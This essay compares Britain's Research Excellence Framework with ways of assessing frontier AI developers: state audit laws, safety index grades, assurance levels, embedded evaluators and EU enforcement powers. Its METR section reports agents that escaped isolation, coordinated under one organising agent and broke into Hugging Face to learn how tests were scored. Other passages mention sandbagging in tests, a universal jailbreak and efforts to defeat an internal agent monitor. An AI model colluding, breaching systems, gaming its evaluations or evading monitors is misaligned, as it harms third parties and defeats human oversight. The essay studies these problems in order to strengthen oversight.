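The REF concentrates funding, as its designers intended. After REF 2014 the top ten universities received half of it, according to figures that Banal-Estañol and colleagues cite. But the distribution hardly changed between 1996 and 2014, even though the formula came to reward higher quality ratings much more steeply. Harris and colleagues, drawing on Lord Stern's review, put the Russell Group's share of English QR funding at between 67% and 71% in every exercise over that period.

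The gap in research between universities could still have grown while their shares stayed stable. In economics and business, Banal-Estañol and colleagues estimate that REF 2014 led each Russell Group university to publish about 39 more articles in top journals over six years. They estimate a gain of about six at other universities, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two groups is only weakly significant. But the share of economics articles that appeared in top journals rose faster at the other universities, which narrowed the gap on that measure.

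Adding impact to the assessment probably helped the larger universities. Pinar and Unlu (2019), in *Evaluating the potential effect of the increased importance of the impact component*, found that bigger submissions, and universities with more outside research income, scored better for impact in REF 2014. They then recalculated the funding for 2017–18 and found that raising the weight of impact from 20% to 25% would have moved about £53 million from publications to impact. The change would have widened the funding gap between universities in most subjects and narrowed the gap between subjects.

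The change could be small for any one department. Clinical medicine at the University of Birmingham would have gained £35,720, less than 1% of the £4.3 million it received from this part of QR funding. The calculation also holds every grade fixed, although universities would have put more effort into impact if it had been worth more.

Assessment may have narrowed the gaps between universities in Italy and New Zealand. Banal-Estañol and colleagues cite studies of both countries that found that universities' scores converged from one exercise to the next. In New Zealand, Buckle, Creedy and Gemmell (2022) traced this to staff turnover and to better work by those who stayed, especially at universities that had started below average. This is some of the best evidence for assessment, because it suggests that a poor grade can prompt a weak university to improve. But it relies on the exercises' own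 scores, which would also converge if weaker universities had simply learned how to present their work.

It is difficult to isolate the effect of any of these exercises on inequality in Britain because universities also compete for public grants for particular projects, as Arnold, Simmonds and colleagues explain in *Research Excellence Framework review* (2018). A university that does well in the REF usually wins many project grants too. Those grants pay for equipment and staff that help it do well again, so it might have pulled ahead even without QR funding.

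### What the exercises cost

Official estimates put the cost of REF 2014 at £246 million and REF 2021 at £471 million. Most of this was the time universities spent preparing, rather than the cost of the panels. The 2021 grades will be used to allocate about £2 billion a year for eight years, so REF 2021 cost about 3% of the money it allocated. REF 2014 cost a little under 2% of the funding it allocated over seven years.

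Part of the increase came from closing a loophole that had let universities leave out eligible staff, after which the number submitted rose from about 52,000 to about 76,000. The cost per person also rose, from roughly £4,700 to £6,200. Inflation explains some of that, and the two estimates come from separate studies that may not have counted the same costs.

Much of the assessment is done twice, because academics read and grade their colleagues' publications to decide which ones to submit to a panel. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* (2025) notes that some research managers call this "internal evaluation" rather than "peer review", since its purpose is to rank the eligible work and predict how it will score. A university that predicts wrongly may lose money for years, so it has reason to be thorough even if this would hardly change the national result.

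Defenders of these exercises think the cost is reasonable. University Alliance's *Lord Stern's review of the Research Excellence Framework* (2016) called the REF "a good use of time and money" and said the government should use its detailed results in other funding decisions. The Alliance represents universities that receive QR funding, so it has an interest in the system, but its members might have been expected to complain because they are outside the Russell Group, which gets most of the money. Geuna and Piolatto (2016) compared the British and Italian systems and gave a similar verdict in their title, "Costly and difficult, but probably worth it (at least for a while)". The qualification matters because the first few exercises may reveal more weak departments than later ones, while the cost recurs every time.

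Geuna and Piolatto also found that Italy's system was cheaper than Britain's because it used citation measures where Britain relied on reviewers. Battistin and Ovidi (2022) propose a compromise for Britain, in which a formula would grade most publications and experts would read only interdisciplinary work and papers in less prominent journals. This would save a lot of reading, but it would also give researchers a stronger reason to chase citations and publish in well-known journals. *Reducing research bureaucracy in UK higher education* explores whether generative AI could help with universities' internal reviews. The saving would depend on whether universities trusted the AI's grades enough to stop reading the papers themselves.

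## What is assessed, against which standard, and how it is graded

The REF specifies in advance that its panels grade a department's research in a named subject. Designers of a frontier AI assessment still have to choose whether to examine a model, a product built on the model, or the whole company, and each choice leaves different dangers unexamined.

### A model, a product or a company

The model is the obvious thing to assess because it might help someone make a weapon, but its abilities also depend on its tools, any other models running alongside it, and how long it is allowed to work on a problem. The assessor therefore has to fix the tools and the amount of computing for the test, and a reassuring result may not hold for a more powerful setup.

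A product is the model customers use, together with its filters, tools and instructions. Assessing products tests the safeguards between the model and the public. But a developer may sell one model as a chatbot, a coding assistant and a service for other companies' software, and a filter that protects one of these may be missing from another. A model that only the company's own staff use is not a product, so a product assessment would not cover it.

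*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues for regulating the company. Much of the paper's case concerns whom a law should cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan think training compute, the usual test, is becoming a worse guide to danger. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved through a new training method and longer thinking before answering, rather than through a much bigger training run. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10²⁶ operations at which SB 1047, a Californian bill of that year, would have applied.

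Even counting the operations is contentious. It is unclear whether a developer should include the computing that generated artificial training data, or a failed run that it had to restart. It is also unclear whether the law covers a covered model's successor if the model discovers a way to train it with less computing. Companies would have a reason to prefer answers that kept their models below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies by their total yearly spending on AI research or computing instead.

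They would also have regulators look at the company's procedures as a whole. Some dangers arise outside the model, such as an employee sabotaging a safety system or a rival stealing the company's training methods. If a model develops dangerous abilities, it will probably do so during training, before there is a finished model to assess.

The objection to company licences, that a sound company can still release a dangerous model, also applies here. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly accept this, since they would allow some rules about models within a regime for companies. In a rough illustration from the summer of 2026, Anthropic had the highest overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes twice a year, but the US government restricted Anthropic's models that June. The government's order does not prove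 that the models were dangerous, but officials could not have determined from the company's good grade whether they were.

A licensing scheme needs to assess both the company and each major model, and a good result on one should not offset a bad result on the other. For a research grant, assessing the company might be enough.

### Keeping promises and making good ones

Suppose a developer's safety framework, the document that sets out which risks it tests for and what it will do about them, promises that outside specialists will check every major model for help with biological weapons. An assessor could ask any of three questions:

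- Did the specialists check the model, as the company promised? (compliance)
- Is a check of this kind good enough? (adequacy)
- Is the chance that the model contributes to a catastrophe acceptably low? (risk)

Compliance is the easiest to audit because the promise is in writing and the company has records of what it did. Two competent auditors will usually agree on whether the records match the promise, and can do so even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

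But a compliance standard can reward developers for promising little. A cautious developer might promise tests by three outside teams and manage only two before release, which the auditor would have to report as a failure. A careless one might promise "appropriate testing", have its own staff run a few quick tests, and get a clean report. After a few such audits, the cautious developer would have reason to make its own promises vaguer.

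The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Compulsory audits cannot have caused this directly, because none had begun. But an auditor who checks only whether a company keeps its own commitments has to apply the weaker version as soon as the company adopts it.

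### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies heavily on companies' own promises. According to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, review it every year, and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

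The law also makes it illegal for a large developer to make a materially false statement about whether it follows its framework, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. But the law does not require anyone outside the company to check. The report on a new model must describe any part outside evaluators played.

SB 1047, the earlier bill, included outside audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, left audits out of SB 53 and has predicted they could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without audits, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This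 seems likely, because an employee or a public incident might reveal that a company had ignored its framework altogether, but a test that staff quietly shortened would probably go unnoticed.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is the fullest defence of the Californian approach. It starts from the problem that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that the state can use to check their claims and write better rules later. Some contributors to the paper have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the companies' reports.

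Singer and colleagues write that one of the choices California must make early is how detailed the frameworks should be. The state will have little to verify unless it requires specific thresholds and tests rather than general statements. If it does require them, officials will have to specify which details a framework must include, which is partly a judgment about whether the framework is adequate.

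### Who decides what is adequate

An assessor needs a standard for judging whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Current industry practice is the easiest comparison, but the whole industry may fall short. Reviewers for the AI Safety Index considered even the companies' more constructive efforts on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that might escape human control, "entirely inadequate". An assessor of a general-purpose model must also first decide which of its uses to examine, a difficulty that Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) raises too. Such a model can write software, give medical advice and plan experiments, so its purpose is less clear than that of the brakes a car inspector checks.

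California has considered two ways to set the standard. Newsom's September order raised the possibility of checking frameworks and risk assessments against standards that an independent verification organisation deemed adequate (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026)). This would in effect have let the assessors set the standard. Under the recommendations he published on 18 November, the state would set baseline standards for every AI company, and independent organisations would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)).

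The November version is better because a compliance audit rewards modest promises only if the company writes them. If the state sets the minimum, auditors can do the checking they are good at, and elected officials are accountable for whether it is high enough. The recommendations are not yet law. Wiblin, who wants the public to campaign for them, notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the legislature returns on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through.

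The public cares most about risk, which is the hardest of the three to assess. To be 95% confident that a safeguard lets through fewer than one dangerous request in 100,000, an assessor would need about 300,000 independent attempts with no failures. Real attackers would also try things the assessor had not thought of, and nobody knows how often a dangerous answer leads to a working weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers still disagree about which properties of a model are dangerous and how to measure them.

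Legislators have avoided naming an acceptable level of risk. Illinois law, for example, defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm, using the same figures as the FRONTIER Act. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the law does not specify whether one chance in a thousand is material. The FRONTIER Act does not name an acceptable probability either.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the state acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers.

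The Act applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Only large developers need an audit, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory that sells very little would therefore not need an audit, however capable its model.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The Act lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased model weights and manages the risks of internal use. The developer decides what to promise on each. It may also weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

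The yearly audit starts on the same date, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which means checking whether the company:

- published a framework on the required subjects and followed it;
- published the required reports on new models;
- sent the state its summaries of the risks from internal use;
- avoided materially false statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

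The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor does not have to check it unless the company makes promises about incidents in its framework.

The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. Like the FRONTIER Act, this Act bans financial ties and fees that depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. This Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to test a model.

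The report must state whether the company has substantially complied. It must describe and explain any material departures, recommend improvements, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. It must also set out the auditor's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

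Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security, though it must generally explain why. If either office asks for the report itself, the developer can still redact them, so state officials may never read the most worrying passages.

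The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include not having an audit, making false statements and failing to follow the framework. For the smallest company that needs an audit, $1 million is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue.

In Illinois, a bad audit does not affect a developer's permission to operate. From 2027, large developers will have to pay a fee and have a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Operating without a statement carries a penalty of $1,000 a day, but the statement, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, covers only identifying details and not the audit result. If an auditor reports that a company broke its own framework, the Attorney General can use the report to seek a penalty, but there is probably no violation to punish if the company followed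 a weak framework.

A federal law could replace the Illinois requirements only if it also required outside audits that were at least substantially equivalent. California and New York have no such rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. No federal audit requirement has yet become law, as Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the updated FRONTIER Act Representative Trahan released in November would set a federal floor.

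### Grades and ranks in the AI Safety Index

The Illinois audit produces something close to a pass or a fail, with an explanation, while the AI Safety Index gives grades. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains, and seven independent experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores.

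The scores use the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, with pluses and minuses in between.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Best domain grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | F |
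| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

A small difference in score can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score is only 0.02 below the usual boundary of 2.3. Each of the six domains has at most seven graders, so if one expert had graded OpenAI a full letter higher in one domain, its overall score would have risen by at least 0.024, roughly enough to restore the C+. Nothing depends on the letter now, but if a large contract did, OpenAI would have good reason to contest every grade. Basing payment on the score rather than the letter would reduce this problem, as it did in British research assessment when whole profiles of work replaced single grades.

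The Index's main weakness is its evidence. The Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and it often cannot tell whether a company has poor safeguards or merely says little about them. It cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting their model weights, although theft of the weights could defeat many other safeguards. Companies can also earn credit for answering the Institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could reasonably object to losing a public benefit because it declined to do either.

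A rank contains even less information than a grade. Anthropic came first with a D+ for existential safety, and a company can rise only because its rivals get worse. Ranks are useful when a government has to choose one of several bidders, but they are a poor basis for a licence because some company will always come first, even if all of them are dangerous.

### Averages and minimum scores

The more important choice is how to combine results from different areas. Here two developers have scores out of 4:

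| | Misuse testing | Security | Governance | Average | Minimum of 2 in each area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | Fails |
| Developer B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Passes |

Averaging gives the developers the same overall grade because A's excellent testing and governance scores offset its low security score. In practice, those strengths may not make up for weak security, because anyone who steals A's model can remove the safeguards that did so well in the misuse tests.

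Which rule is better depends on whether the areas back one another up. In an invented example, an area with a score of 4 has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, an area with a 3 has a 3% chance, and an area with a 1 has a 20% chance, and the failures are independent. If a failure in any one area is enough to cause a catastrophe, the yearly chance of one is about 22% for A and 9% for B. If all three areas have to fail, the chance is about 2 in 100,000 for A and 2.7 in 100,000 for B, which makes A slightly safer. Slightly different percentages would produce the same reversal.

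Minimum scores therefore suit areas where a single failure could cause serious harm, such as the security of the weights or safeguards against a model helping with biological weapons. An average suits areas where a high score in one can make up for a low score in another, and harms small enough to repair. It may also be good enough for dividing up research money. A government could combine the two rules by requiring minimum scores for a licence and paying more for better grades above them, much as Poland does with university disciplines.

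Minimum scores make measurement errors more serious, because a single error can fail a company. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound company in each area, and the errors are independent, the company has a 14% chance of failing at least one area when there are three and a 40% chance when there are ten. Legislators should therefore reserve minimum scores for a few critical areas and allow a second assessment after a borderline failure. Each area should also be narrow. Under a single minimum for "security", good locks on the office doors might make up for poor protection of the model weights.

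The hardest problem is deciding where to set the minimum grade. If governments had required at least a C− in every domain of the summer 2026 Index, all nine companies would have failed, because each scored below that in existential safety. Officials would then have had to withhold every licence or lower the standard until at least one company passed.

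## What assessors must be able to see and to compel

Graders for the AI Safety Index often could not tell whether a company had weak safeguards or merely published little about them. An assessor whose findings decide a licence or a contract needs better evidence. That requires access to the company's information and often the power to act if the company refuses. An assessor can have access without power. In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers studied more than a thousand confidential records at OpenAI, though they had no legal right to see them. A regulator with the power to demand any document may still learn little if it doesn't know which documents exist.

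### What each kind of access can check

A developer's safety claims range from how its chatbot answers to how its board makes decisions, and assessors cannot check them all with a single kind of access.

| What the assessor gets | A claim that needs it | Why less is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Outside queries to the model | "Our chatbot refuses to help make a virus more dangerous." | Published results may come from a different version |
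| Versions without safeguards | "The model could not help much even if our filters failed." | A refusal hides what the model is able to do |
| Model internals, such as the weights and the activity inside the network | "The model is not holding back in tests." | Deliberate failure and real inability can produce the same answers |
| Training records | "We have trained no other model this capable." | Tests of one model reveal nothing about another that nobody mentions |
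| Logs of internal use | "Our agents have not tried to get round our controls." | A model may behave differently at work and in a test |
| Security arrangements | "No employee could copy the weights unnoticed." | The model's answers reveal nothing about who can reach its files |
| Board papers and decision records | "Directors knew of the safety team's objections when they approved the release." | A published policy describes only what should have happened |
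| Staff interviews | "Our engineers follow the written procedure even when a deadline is close." | Staff can fill in the forms correctly and work differently |

Developers do not always provide even the first kind properly. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request, after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But the Institute could not run proper tests on the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only the company's word that the fix worked. To check it, the Institute should have needed only a working copy of the final version and enough time, not any trade secrets.

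Versions without safeguards matter most for judging the worst case. An attacker might find a new jailbreak, or steal the weights and remove the safeguards, and the assessor wants to know how much the model would then help the attacker. With access to internals, assessors can also train the model briefly on a task it seems unable to do. If the ability appears almost at once, the model may have had it all along. These methods don't give certainty, and Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to know whether results hold outside the settings that evaluators tested.

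Comparing a company's training records with its computing capacity can reveal a model the company has not mentioned, because training uses so much computing. Suppose a company's computers could have performed 10²⁷ operations over a quarter, and its records account for 90% of that. The remaining 10²⁶ operations would be enough to train a model at the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Idle or broken machines might explain the whole gap, so the assessor would need maintenance logs as well as training logs.

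Companies have shared some internal documents with outside reviewers for years. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk in 2025, it received the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. When it reviewed a later report, METR saw five passages that the public version left out and got answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). A draft internal critique is especially useful because it shows an outsider what worried the company's own sceptics. But Anthropic supplied all of this material, and a reviewer who relies on the company for documents would not learn of one that nobody had mentioned.

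### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor must take on trust. Their estimates of cost and readiness date from January 2026, and the researchers describe the costs as highly uncertain.

| Level | Time needed | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about itself | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
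| 2. Moderate | Several months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with some preparation |
| 3. High | Several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied encryption | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

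Suppose a developer claims that it tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks and found little danger. At the first level, the auditor runs its own tests on several versions, reads a limited set of documents and talks to a few key people. It might report that it found no evidence of serious danger in three weeks of testing. It would probably miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and it would not catch a developer that was trying to hide something.

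At the second level, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, removes the safeguards, and reads the records of who approved the release. It also confirms that the model it examined is the one customers use. This should expose careless work and cherry-picked test results, but the auditor could still miss a second, secret model.

An auditor at the third level watches training runs and important decisions as they happen, and may investigate anything that concerns it. At the fourth level, the auditor assumes the company is trying to cheat. Several independent teams inspect buildings without warning, pay rewards to staff who report hidden computing, and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses for this level such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

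A market leader could easily afford several million dollars a year, so money is not the main obstacle to the top two levels. The third level requires accounting for the company's computing well enough to rule out large hidden training runs, which Brundage and colleagues call technically challenging. It also requires a much better understanding of what happens inside models, automatic detection of changes in their behaviour, and several accredited auditors whom the company does not pay. The fourth would need hardware that can prove what it has run, and record-keeping software that experts have mathematically verified.

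Making a licence depend on an audit raises the level of audit required. Brundage and colleagues recommend higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners, and few incentives are stronger than the risk of losing a main product. The second level assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor, which may be reasonable for a voluntary audit but is less so when failing would cost the company billions. Until the third level is feasible, a licensing regulator will need other protections against deception, such as penalties for lying and employees who are free to speak.

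### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented recent test of outside access followed an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, models that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. A large share of the exercises were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and some 700 of them broke into Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the exercises were scored.

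METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and the terms on which METR studied them. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including each agent's raw written reasoning, and a collection of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

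The original plan was a two-day visit. For the first two visits, the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out how incomplete this set was, OpenAI invited it back and provided a much broader one, which changed the findings. The team had believed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of the agents' project. On the third visit it learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had organised hundreds of others. The team could also check for itself whether the new set was complete. It picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

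The team had the transcripts, but there was too much text for people to read it all. If the average transcript ran to a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full time would need more than 30 years to read them all, and many transcripts were several times longer than that. The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, whose mistakes took some time to notice. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also run about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out.

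The team could not query the research model behind the other 95% or so. OpenAI said it had shut that model down, encrypted it and made it unavailable to its own researchers too. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It had to request data, so it needed to know what to ask for.

OpenAI set the period that the investigation covered, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking exercises had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded several subjects that a regulator would care about:

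- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems;
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern;
- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

METR had wanted more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had called for investigations into the "motives" behind such behaviour and how training and working conditions had produced them.

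OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI let it publish only 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from what the report itself noted.

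The report is strong evidence of what the agents did, because the team could check the account against the agents' own messages. It provides almost no basis for deciding whether OpenAI deserved a licence. METR, which was working by invitation, also acknowledged that while writing and editing it considered that a report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in next time. This influenced some of its choices, although it stands by its conclusions. An assessor with a right to return would not have had to weigh that risk.

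### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue for this arrangement because evaluators who work on the premises can see how a company uses its models internally and follow up on what they find. It can also be more secure than sending material out. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to start with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. They also want evaluators to have a clear route for raising urgent concerns.

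Anthropic has gone further than OpenAI. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that it first named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, desks, and much the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that staff may share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

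METR is the only evaluator on these terms. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* notes that those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. Even METR's access would not meet the third assurance level, because an auditor at that level can examine any system, process or decision, and METR cannot see the architecture.

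OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review the company's tests of how well models follow their developers' intentions. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers.

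These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff have six weeks from early December. OpenAI must approve each staff member and decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. They may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

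Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how much a rule about conversations can matter. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion with anyone else who approaches it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in March, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it some other way, according to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but if the logs are outside Apollo's agreed access, OpenAI decides whether the public hears about the gap.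 Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its agreements also go beyond what any law required. But thezvi points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which most licensing schemes would need to establish first.

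Narrow assessments can still produce useful findings. In October a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. Since mid-October, METR has also published reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

### What the European Union can demand

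All of these arrangements depend on the company's consent. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets officials demand access from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Four articles matter most:

1. Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for false or incomplete answers.
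2. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. The Commission can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work.
3. Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also make a company's own offer to fix a problem legally binding.
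4. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. They apply to companies that deliberately or carelessly break the rules, refuse documents or access, or ignore a required measure.

For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine is $600 million, compared with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. The threat of a $600 million fine gives the Commission's demands force, even though the articles call them requests. Article 93 also allows consequences to follow from a finding, which METR's investigation lacked.

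The powers have gaps. These articles do not provide for entering a company's offices or questioning its staff. The usual process starts with documents, so the AI Office may spend months reading before it tests anything. The Act also generally does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was not meant for release, and OpenAI might well argue that the Commission had no right to examine it. That argument would be harder to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on public sale.

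The Commission has been able to use these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so the text of the Act is still the best guide to what they can achieve. Evaluators entered OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn under private agreements with the companies.

### Powers that a condition would add

A condition gives the assessor some leverage even without further legal powers. If the developer has to show that it is safe, the assessor can treat a missing record as a reason not to pass the developer. Financial auditors similarly qualify or withhold their opinion when a company has not given them enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, with a fair process for settling disputes.

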